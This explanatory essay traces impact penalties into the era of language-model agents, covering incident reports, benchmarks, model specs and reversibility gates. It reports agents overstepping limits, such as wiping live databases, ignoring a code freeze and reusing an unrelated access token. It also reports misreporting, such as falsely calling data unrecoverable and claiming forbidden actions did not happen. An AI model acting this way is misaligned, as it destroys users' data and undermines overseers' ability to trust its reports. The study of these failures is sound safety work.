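Impact penalties were of little use to people building language models. Relative reachability needed a list of states and a simulator, and even attainable utility preservation (AUP) needed a no-op (an action that does nothing) and an environment in which the agent could practise.

One can force a text model into this framework by treating the text so far as the state and each new token (a word or part of a word) as an action. The result is useless. Suppose the model chooses among 50,000 tokens and writes replies of fixed length $n$, so that there are $50{,}000^n$ possible replies. Before it writes anything, it can still produce all of them. After the first token, it can produce only those that begin with that token, so it has lost a fraction of

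$$1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000} = 0.99998$$

Suppose relative reachability counts complete replies and the baseline is to have written nothing yet. The first token then gets the same penalty whether the reply is a recipe or instructions for deleting a database, because the model cannot take back any token and each one rules out the same share of the replies still possible.

An impact penalty for a chat system could instead measure changes in the world outside the conversation. But an early chat system had no access to files, accounts or machinery, and affected that world only through its readers. Doing nothing was easy to define, since the system could just not reply, but there was very little damage for a penalty to measure. The serious complaints about chat systems concerned false statements, offensive text and dangerous advice, which developers could look for in the replies.

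Pretrained models also had much of the information about what people value that impact penalties were meant to do without. People often write about broken vases, spilled coffee and deleted files. A model trained to predict such text can generate the instruction that a robot should walk around a vase, without anyone measuring how many future states contain an intact one. This probably made a value-free measure of impact look less necessary, although that is an inference from the timing, and neither Krakovna nor Turner gave it as a reason.

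### Built-in penalties and human oversight

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared a built-in penalty with teaching an agent through demonstrations or human feedback. They doubted that an agent would learn a general rule against side effects this way, because that would depend on how varied the supervised situations were and how well the agent generalized from them. They expected a built-in penalty to be "more robust and more reliably result in avoiding" side effects, and suggested combining the two approaches to reduce the human input needed.

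The following years weakened the argument for that expectation without testing it directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT in 2022, with comparisons from about 40 contractors. Most of the examples were in English, but the model also became better at following instructions in other languages and about computer code. The variety that Krakovna and colleagues thought oversight would have to supply came largely from pretraining, so a fairly small amount of feedback improved the model's behavior well beyond the examples it covered.

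The contractors, however, were judging text. They could see whether a reply was rude or unhelpful, but the replies did not take actions such as deleting files. Success at this kind of task is only indirect evidence that feedback teaches a system to avoid damage when it acts. Gallego's later experiments with the box gave mixed evidence. The language models pushed it into the corner despite what they had learned from text and feedback, but warnings from a monitor, a very simple form of oversight, usually prevented this.

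No one seems to have compared impact penalties and human feedback on the same task with a capable language model in these years. Human feedback became standard mainly because it worked on the products companies were selling, and it needed no simulator or list of states.

### Harm in text games

Researchers who still wanted to measure damage by agents turned to text adventure games, where a language model could act by typing commands, without a robot or a screen. Hendrycks and colleagues had built one such test from 25 games in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), labelling the games' events as morally good or bad. They then trained agents to play while a language model that had learned ordinary moral judgments checked each possible command. If the model judged a command immoral, the program subtracted a fixed amount from that command's Q-value.

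This method still penalizes actions, but it uses a learned moral judgment instead of a baseline and a deviation measure. It reduced immoral behaviour without making the agents worse at the games. It would also permit a large harmless change and forbid a small cruel one, which AUP and relative reachability could not reliably do. But it depends entirely on the language model detecting the harm from the wording of a command.

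*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, a 2023 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues, introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which applied the idea on a larger scale. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games written by humans, with more than half a million scenes in total. At each step the agent reads a scene and picks one of the listed choices. It earns points for achievements in the game, such as winning a romance or ruling a country.

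Labelling so many scenes by hand would have been very expensive, so Pan and colleagues used a language model, and found its labels more accurate than those of the human annotators they had hired. The labels cover ethical violations such as deception, theft and vandalism; harm to other characters' wellbeing; and gains in power. Power here means what a reader would recognize as power in the story, such as money or influence over others. Turner's definition would have required knowing the value of every situation under many different goals. Pan and colleagues added up the labels over a playthrough to score the agent, then compared its scores with those of an agent that chose actions at random.

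Agents trained by reinforcement learning to collect achievements tended to seek power and harm others. Agents based on GPT-4 earned fewer points and did less harm. Telling a language-model agent to behave morally reduced the harm further, but the agent usually earned fewer points as well. Pan and colleagues concluded that reward and ethical behaviour were somewhat in tension, but that agents could improve on both at once.

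MACHIAVELLI gave researchers a way to score harm by language-model agents without a no-op or a list of states. It is less suited to side effects in the original sense, because the games' writers had to think of every harm and put it into the story. An agent that betrays an ally for an achievement has usually just read about the ally, whereas the box robot's designer never mentioned the vase, and an agent tidying a disk may not know that anyone needs the files it deletes. Testing for that kind of damage required agents with tools. ToolEmu, also from 2023, began to provide such tests by using a language model to simulate the tools.

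## Software agents that destroy data: incidents and tests (2023–2026)

By 2025, people were giving software agents (language models that act through tools such as a command line or a database) access to important data. Some of these agents caused losses much like the one Weld and Etzioni imagined in 1994, in which a softbot freed disk space by deleting documents that nobody had backed up. Most accounts of the incidents come from the person who lost the data, and early versions were often wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

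### Five incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit. The service's agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran commands that erased the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent could reach that database because Replit used the same one for testing and for the live app, which Lemkin had not realized.

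The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception but mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may just have made up an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

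SaaStr says that Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change code during the freeze. This often-repeated detail is uncertain, because in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the remark about eleven warnings follows a complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The warnings may therefore have concerned invented data. The freeze itself is not in dispute, and The Register quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent violated it again on July 20.

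PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It found an access token that Crane had stored in an unrelated file for managing web domains, and used it to send a single delete command. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the volume, which held the live data, was deleted in nine seconds.

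Railway kept a customer's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so Crane believed they were gone too and restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the company also kept backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), which reproduced an April 27 post by Crane confirming the recovery. Crane had written that every Railway token gave complete access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project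 or environment, but admitted that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

Whether the PocketOS deletion was irreversible depended on who was trying to undo it. Crane could not, but Railway could. It also depended on the route the agent took. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. (Railway has since added the delay there too.)

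In the third incident, a developer reworking the comparison pages of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026) recounts the developer's story from Reddit in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with a program's code. To compare two versions of the structure, Prisma empties a "shadow" database and replays old changes in it. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow.

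Prisma reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the out-of-date list of changes did not include them. A few minutes later the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done. Backups saved part of the data, and the developer could rebuild most of the rest from other sources.

In September 2026 another developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, but one job was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and so deleted files in the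 live project. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer could not recover the files' history. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that 48,218 files were deleted in 103 seconds. Both reports rely on a single Reddit post that no longer exists, so this is the least well supported of the four accounts so far.

The last case is a first-hand complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user wanted a simple version of the command-line program PowerShell and asked the Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, to move downloaded source code to a drive with more space. The user reports that the agent wiped about 240 gigabytes from that drive, including personal folders outside the project.

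Claude was the model in three of these five incidents. This may only be because many programmers use it and the press readily covers it. The Codex case suggests the problem is not specific to one developer's models.

### Three causes

The 2016 literature described an agent that foresees the damage and goes ahead because its objective does not penalize it. A software agent may also cause damage because it is wrong about what a command will affect, or because it disregards an instruction that would have prevented the damage. A mistaken agent, unlike an indifferent one, would not have run the command had it known the full effect.

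| Incident | Foresaw a loss and went ahead | Mistaken about the effect | Disregarded an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | unclear | unclear | yes |
| PocketOS | partly | yes | yes |
| Shadow database | no sign of it | yes | none reported |
| Windows junctions | no sign of it | yes | none reported |
| Codex | unclear | unclear | none reported |

None of the five matches the 2016 problem exactly. PocketOS comes closest, because the agent meant to delete a volume that nobody had asked it to delete. However, it was wrong about which data the volume held.

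Much of the evidence about causes is text that the agents wrote afterwards, when their users demanded an explanation. The Cursor agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and the Replit agent wrote that it had panicked. A model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command. The commands are better evidence. One agent passed the live database to Prisma as disposable. It would not have done so knowingly if it wanted to keep the database, and it had simpler ways to destroy it, so a mistake about the effect explains the command well even if we ignore the agent's own account.

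Accidental deletions by software agents seem to be common. Tom's Hardware reported two cases. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a clash between variables caused the deletion.

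Whether an agent disregarded an instruction can also be unclear. The rule that the Cursor agent quoted after the deletion prohibited destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the rule did not strictly cover it. Yudkowsky described this weakness of blacklists on Arbital. But the agent also had a rule against guessing, which it clearly broke. Replit's code freeze covered every change, so it had no such gap.

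The three causes do not cover every failure. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, cite a list of agent failures from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. In one failure, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a particular record and the agent deletes the whole table. The agent knows what its command will do and is trying to follow the instruction, but it has misunderstood the task.

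### What an impact penalty could have done

An impact penalty can count only the effects that the agent predicts. Suppose that a step in the task is worth $v$ to the agent, that deleting the live data has impact $d$, and that the agent gives probability $p$ to the command reaching that data. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the agent goes ahead if

$$v > \lambda\, p\, d$$

Let $v$ be 10, $d$ be 1,000 and $\lambda$ be 1. The agent holds back only if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance of hitting the live data. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 lowers this threshold to 0.1%, but it also multiplies the penalty for every harmless deletion by ten. If clearing a temporary folder has an impact of 1.5, its penalty rises from 1.5 to 15, and the agent will refuse to do it for a gain of 10. If the agent thinks there is no chance of hitting the live data ($p = 0$), changing $\lambda$ makes no difference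 to whether it avoids that harm.

Simulating the deletion first would not have corrected the mistake. The agent in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds compared futures using a perfect simulator, but an agent that mistakes a junction for a folder would simulate deleting a folder.

A penalty could still help an agent that is slightly unsure, because it makes checking worthwhile. Suppose that looking up what a volume contains lowers the score by 0.1 points and always gives the right answer. The agent can expect $10(1-p) - 0.1$ points if it checks first and $10 - 1{,}000p$ if it doesn't, so checking is better whenever $p$ is above about 0.01%. Without a check, the agent would give up the deletion only if $p$ were above 1%. The benefit depends on the agent having some doubt to begin with, and on that doubt being roughly in proportion to the danger.

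The penalty might also have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but for the wrong reason. Relative reachability would have counted the loss of even a staging volume, because the agent cannot restore the data on it. That reasoning does not extend to the other two mistakes, because Prisma is supposed to empty the shadow database and the developer wanted the testing environment rebuilt.

An impact penalty may have an advantage over a written rule when an agent disregards instructions, as Replit's did, because the penalty is applied during training and does not depend on the agent obeying its prompt. But this assumes that the trained agent avoids what the penalty discouraged, and Turner's doubts about inner alignment apply to that assumption.

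It may be easier to change the tool. On the day Antipov's report appeared, Prisma's maker published *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post advertising a new version with no reset command and no shadow database. Madden writes that the new design removes these ways of failing altogether. The post is promotional, but a tool with no shadow database cannot treat a live database as one. Saisubramanian and colleagues had suggested much the same for robots when they proposed rolling up the rug.

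### ToolEmu and the incentive to proceed

Incident reports describe failures but don't show how often agents handle the same situation correctly, which tests can measure. ToolEmu, an early test by Ruan and colleagues, used a language model to simulate the agent's tools, so an agent could "send" a payment or "delete" a file without anyone having to build a banking system or a file system. The requests were well-meant but left out details, so the agent had to decide whether to ask, check or guess.

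ToolEmu had 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, with failures that included losing money, deleting data and exposing private information. Agents invented missing inputs and continued despite ambiguous instructions. The failure rates describe models from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. The method was also limited because a language model simulated the tools by generating plausible outputs. A quirk such as Railway's missing confirmation step would appear only if the model happened to generate it.

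Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the usual ways of scoring agents encourage this behaviour, which they call compliance bias. AgentBench, a widely used test, checks some database tasks by comparing the final table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a record's number gets the same score as one that looked it up. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, limits the number of steps an agent can take, and extra checks use up those steps. Other tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to continue and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

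This is the omitted-feature problem from the first discussions of side effects, but in the test instead of the reward function. If caution does not affect a score, developers who select models by that score have no reason to prefer a cautious one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also blame training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer confident answers. They cite studies of chat systems that agree too readily with their users. The same training could plausibly make agents act recklessly, but that is an inference from the studies.

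### Knowing when to stop

A test of caution has to penalize needless refusals as well, or an agent could pass by doing nothing. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses paired tasks. Each pair has one version in which the agent has everything it needs and should act, and another in which a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, the instruction may leave out a necessary detail, a tool may fail, or two records may contradict each other.

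The agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets 0%. An agent that acts with probability $q$ regardless of the task gets both versions right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%.

The 263 pairs are set in 42 simulated environments with working tools. About half ask the agent to change something, for example by deleting a file or sending an email, and the rest ask for a report. A program checks whether the agent took the action it should not have taken, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message amounts to a refusal or a question. Liu and colleagues ran each of 17 models once on every task.

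| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Mean of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, are practically tied. Gemini was better at completing tasks, while Opus was the only model of the 17 that held back more reliably than it acted. Within each model, success at acting in one version of a pair was nearly unrelated to success at holding back in the other, and if anything the correlation was slightly negative. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back.

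The prospect of changing something apparently had little influence on whether these models stopped. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that change something and 61.8% of tasks that only produce a report, though one would hope for more caution before an action with side effects. Because the two kinds of task have different scoring rules, Liu and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts alone. The judge classed 63% of the final messages as refusals for the first kind and 62% for the second.

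Some failures did no damage. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no forbidden action but also failed to refuse or ask a question. In 19.7%, it took a forbidden action and did not refuse. In another 2.6%, which Liu and colleagues consider the most dangerous, it took a forbidden action and then claimed it had not. Many of the tasks involve no change to the world, so these figures don't measure how often agents act destructively.

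Some individual cases were destructive. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the simulated user without a seat. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, the largest amount in any case, and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

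In tasks where the agent had to discover the problem while working, a tool had already given it the decisive information in 74% of its failures, and it carried on. The incidents, by contrast, seemed to be caused mainly by mistakes about what an action would do. In the tests, the agent may have failed to connect the information with what it was about to do, or given it too little weight, and the test does not distinguish these possibilities. An impact penalty is more likely to help with this kind of failure than with a junction that looks like a folder, because the agent already has evidence of the harm.

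A language model wrote the tasks, but three human annotators reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. The study did not include Opus 5, the model in the shadow database incident. The newest models it tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

### Doing the same thing twice

An agent can also cause a side effect by repeating an action that has already worked. Suppose it tells a server to charge a customer and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, or the server may have made the charge but its confirmation was lost. The agent may charge the customer twice if it tries again, or leave the bill unpaid if it gives up.

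In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a simulation called LIMBO to test how agents handle disruptions. It has six services, including billing, email and software release, and introduces twelve kinds of disruption. A hidden ledger records every action that took effect. Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes, most of which included an explicit instruction that every action should happen exactly once.

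When only the confirmation was lost, the agent could check whether the action had gone through. The strongest models did so, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models. Without the explicit instruction, weaker and faster models duplicated actions much more often, while the strongest did as well as before.

The same check fails if the first request is only delayed. Suppose an agent starts a software release, gets no reply, and looks at the list of releases. It finds nothing, so it starts another. Then the first request arrives and the server runs both. In such cases the strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. Their rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, even though the agent had sent it once and received an ordinary confirmation.

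Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of delayed requests in general. The proof compares a case where the first request is lost forever with one where it arrives after a long delay. Until it arrives, the agent sees exactly the same things in both cases. An agent that is sure to finish its task in the first case must eventually send the request again. If the original is still delayed at that point in the second case, the agent resends the request there too, and the original then arrives as well.

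The proof leaves room for an agent that knows the maximum delay. If a request can take at most $\Delta$ seconds to arrive and a completed action takes up to $\ell$ seconds to appear in the records, the agent can wait $\Delta + \ell$ seconds and then check. Few real services publish such a limit. In one of Li's conditions, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The fraction of these requests still on their way after $w$ seconds is

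$$\frac{\ln(7200/w)}{\ln(7200/40)}$$

which is 48% after ten minutes and still 13% after an hour.

No penalty can tell the agent whether its request was lost or carried out. A penalty for duplicates could make the agent wait longer or ask a person, but a strong enough one would also stop it from resending requests that were lost. Engineers normally prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The server carries out a request with a given label at most once, so resending it with the same label is harmless. When every service in the simulation accepted such keys, the agents used them in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

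Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. The Replit agent made the opposite error when it said that recoverable data was gone. Because an agent can understate or overstate the damage, its own report is poor evidence, and Li relied on the ledger for this reason.

### From test scores to ordinary use

None of these tests measures how often agents do damage in everyday work. The designers put a trap in half of AgentAbstain's tasks, and LIMBO deliberately disrupts requests that usually go through. For a given task, the chance of damage is

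$$P(\text{damage}) = P(\text{trap}) \times P(\text{damage} \mid \text{trap})$$

and the tests estimate only the second factor. Suppose an agent falls into one trap in five. If one ordinary task in 100 contains a trap, it will do damage in one task out of 500. If only one in 100,000 does, the figure is one in 500,000. The same test score is compatible with both.

The second factor may not carry over either. A benchmark contains only the traps that its designers thought of or their language model generated. A developer watching the screen may interrupt a real agent before it finishes, but nobody is there to stop an agent running overnight.

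The incidents have the reverse problem, because they show that damage happens but not how often. Nobody knows how many similar losses went unreported, or how many agents rebuilt a testing environment without trouble. Vendors of safety products have a reason to collect the most alarming cases, and a story about a lost company database is more likely to spread on social media than one about a lost afternoon's work. Estimating a rate would require records of all the tasks that agents carried out, including the uneventful ones, and those records are mostly held by the companies running the agents.

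## Rules, training and run-time checks against irreversible actions (2025–2026)

Developers try to prevent such losses partly by describing the behaviour they want and training their models towards it. OpenAI publishes such a description, the *Model Spec* (2025), which has a section called "Control and communicate side effects". Under this section, a model working on a task should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and keep each action in proportion to the goal. Neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override this rule.

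OpenAI uses "side effect" more broadly than the gridworld researchers did, to include money a user has agreed to spend on a ticket as well as files nobody wanted to lose. The model should disturb the user and other people as little as possible, and should prefer a change it can reverse itself to one the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. In one example, a user wants to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead so the user can recover them.

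For longer tasks, the model and the user need a shared "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It must then stay within the agreed scope, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. Such a rule would have forbidden the deletion at PocketOS.

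These instructions contain no baseline, deviation measure or penalty weight. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes them as considerations for the model to balance against finishing the task quickly and well. The model therefore has to judge how much weight to give them, which the designer of an impact penalty would have set with a number, $\lambda$.

OpenAI acknowledged in the same article that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. Training may lag behind the text, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also do the right thing in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Turner had a similar fear about agents trained with an impact penalty.

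On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organized around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI said it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions give no guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets a comparable general aim for Claude, to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive".

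### Teaching a model what its tools do

A rule about irreversible actions helps only if the model recognizes them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to train small open models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters to do this. They built a simulated office, EffectWorld, in which every tool has one of four declared effects. A "pure" tool only computes something, such as the date of next Friday. A "read" tool looks at data without changing it. A "write" tool makes a change that can be corrected later, such as moving a meeting. A "destructive" tool does something that can't be undone, such as deleting a meeting or paying for an order. Sending an email also counts as destructive, because the recipients will have read it.

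The declarations also list which records a tool reads or changes, and whether using it twice does more than using it once. A program can then replay an agent's actions and check them against three rules: the agent must get the user's confirmation before every destructive action, must not repeat an action that would create a duplicate, and must read a record before changing it. The program also marks a task as failed if the agent changed anything outside the goal. This tests directly for side effects, but it works only because the simulated office has a complete list of records and every task has a precise goal.

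Before training, the model Qwen3-4B completed 53% of 498 office tasks. It changed unrelated records in 10% of them and took 94 destructive actions without confirmation. Training on correct examples raised its success rate to 99% and eliminated the violations.

Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the model 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The untrained model made 7 purchases, cancellations or refunds without confirmation. After training, the number rose to between 24 and 37, depending on which public examples the training data included, although the model's overall success rate also rose, from 74% to between 79% and 83%. The trained model paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying an item. When the user objected to the wording of its answer, it paid again.

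This is probably because only the checking program used the declarations. The model saw each tool's name, description and inputs, and apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to fix this by writing each tool's declared effect into its description. They also varied the names of the office tools in a third of the office examples, so that the model could not rely on names. Unconfirmed destructive actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, and violations per task did not fall significantly. Kovalenko and Redchych suspected that the model needed to see destructive tools under many more names.

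Two other changes to the training data increased the number of unconfirmed actions. Examples in which the right tool was missing, so that the model should decline, raised it from 24 to 42. Examples in which the available tools were related to the request but could not fulfil it raised it to 64. The first kind of example made another model, Falcon3-3B, almost stop using the shop's tools, and its actions per task fell from 6.2 to 0.01. It was safe only because it did almost nothing, like an agent whose penalty weight is too high.

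Kovalenko and Redchych also trained the model on pairs of a correct next step and a wrong one, such as cancelling a meeting when the agent should have asked first. They concluded that these pairs added nothing to what the model learned from correct examples. That conclusion is slightly too strong for confirmation, because one training method, direct preference optimization, cut unconfirmed actions in the shop from 24 to 5, although it also lowered the success rate from 84% to 67%.

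Larger models may generalize better. In this study, the smallest models were the worst at applying what they learned in the office to the shop, and all the models tested are much smaller than those behind most commercial agents.

### Five classes of reversibility

A *gate* is a check outside the model that holds back a proposed action until a rule or a person allows it. It does not depend on what the model has learned, but someone has to decide which actions it should stop. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed sorting actions into five classes:

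| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
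| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorization |

Exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion did not meet the second condition, because the founder needed Railway to restore the data.

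Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. R4, the least reversible class, therefore contains more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. The registry counts each tool once however often agents use it, so this share does not measure how many of agents' changes are irreversible. Additional rules lower the class of some tools when the request is harmless, and the gate treats any tool it does not recognize as R4.

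The Model Context Protocol already lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare the classes derived from these marks with the registry for 481 tools, and found differences for 118 of them. A tool's maker cannot use the marks to show that an effect is compensable, as when a customer can get a refund for a small fee.

It is hard to know which labels are right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, while 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and 6 put it in a more reversible one. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might notice the change or who would have to carry out the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledged that even the matching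 ratings are not independent support, because the two of them built the scheme, the registry and the gate they were testing.

Their gate normally asks a person before any action in R2, R3 or R4. To see how often it would interrupt, they applied it to records of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two agent benchmarks. Over the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simpler gate that only distinguished reading from writing. The more detailed classes therefore did not reduce the number of requests, contrary to Waghmare and Sufi's hypothesis.

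This is probably because the new gate can avoid a request only when a change is fully restorable, and few changes are. A system can make more changes restorable by saving a copy of a file before the agent edits it, but only 15 of 59 additions to files in the recorded runs met the conditions for this. Of those 15, one was in an ordinary run and 14 were in runs where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent to find.

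The gate did better at stopping attacks. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the responsible action in 29 runs where the agent had carried out the attacker's goal. Their gate would have held back all 29 actions, and the simpler gate 18. The difference of 11 depends on treating a web visit as a possible leak once the agent has read private data. This precaution is sensible, but its success here is weak evidence that the gate would prevent accidental damage.

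### Searching for a way back

A tool's class can depend on the situation. For example, a customer may be able to cancel a flight for free today but not tomorrow. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) therefore built a gate that checks the current state and searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one. If it finds none, or none good enough, it blocks the action.

The search relies on a catalogue, written by hand, of how each tool's effects can be reversed. Every entry has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for the curator's confidence in it. The score $\phi$ of one step in an undo sequence depends on the kind of reversal:

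| What the catalogue lists | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | $w$ |
| An inverse that works under some condition | $w$ if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A remedy that leaves some loss, such as a cancellation fee | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action affects someone or something outside the system | 0 |

The whole sequence $\pi$ gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate lets the action through only if

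$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u) \geq 0.80$$

Suppose undoing a booking takes two steps. The first has an exact inverse with a weight of 0.99. The second is a refund with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores $0.95 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.76$. The sequence takes the score of its weakest step, 0.76, so the gate blocks the booking. If the refund's loss were 0.1, the sequence would score 0.855 and the gate would allow the booking.

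Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models acting as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They planned 150 runs for each combination of model and company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. With the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models (from 0.29 to 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B) and fell for the two stronger ones. The largest drop was in the shop, where gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

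A cruder gate might have worked as well for the airline. In one test, Kang and colleagues allowed the search to use only exact inverses. The airline's catalogue has none, so the gate blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the test provides no evidence that searching for an undo sequence helped. A weak agent often makes the wrong change to a booking, so it may do better when it makes fewer changes.

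In the shop, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. It blocked returns 150 times for gpt-oss-120B alone, because the catalogue marked them as affecting the outside world. But customers contact a shop to return things, so the task can require these actions. Under an impact penalty, a large enough task reward could justify them. POLAR's score has no term for the task's value, so a required action and a pointless one get the same score if they are equally hard to undo.

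Choosing the 0.80 threshold is also much like choosing a penalty weight. In a separate set of 996 recorded decisions, at least one proposed action passed a threshold of 0.50 every time. At 0.80, at least one action still passed in every shop decision, but in only 37% of the airline decisions. Kang and colleagues did not test how well agents would perform at the lower threshold.

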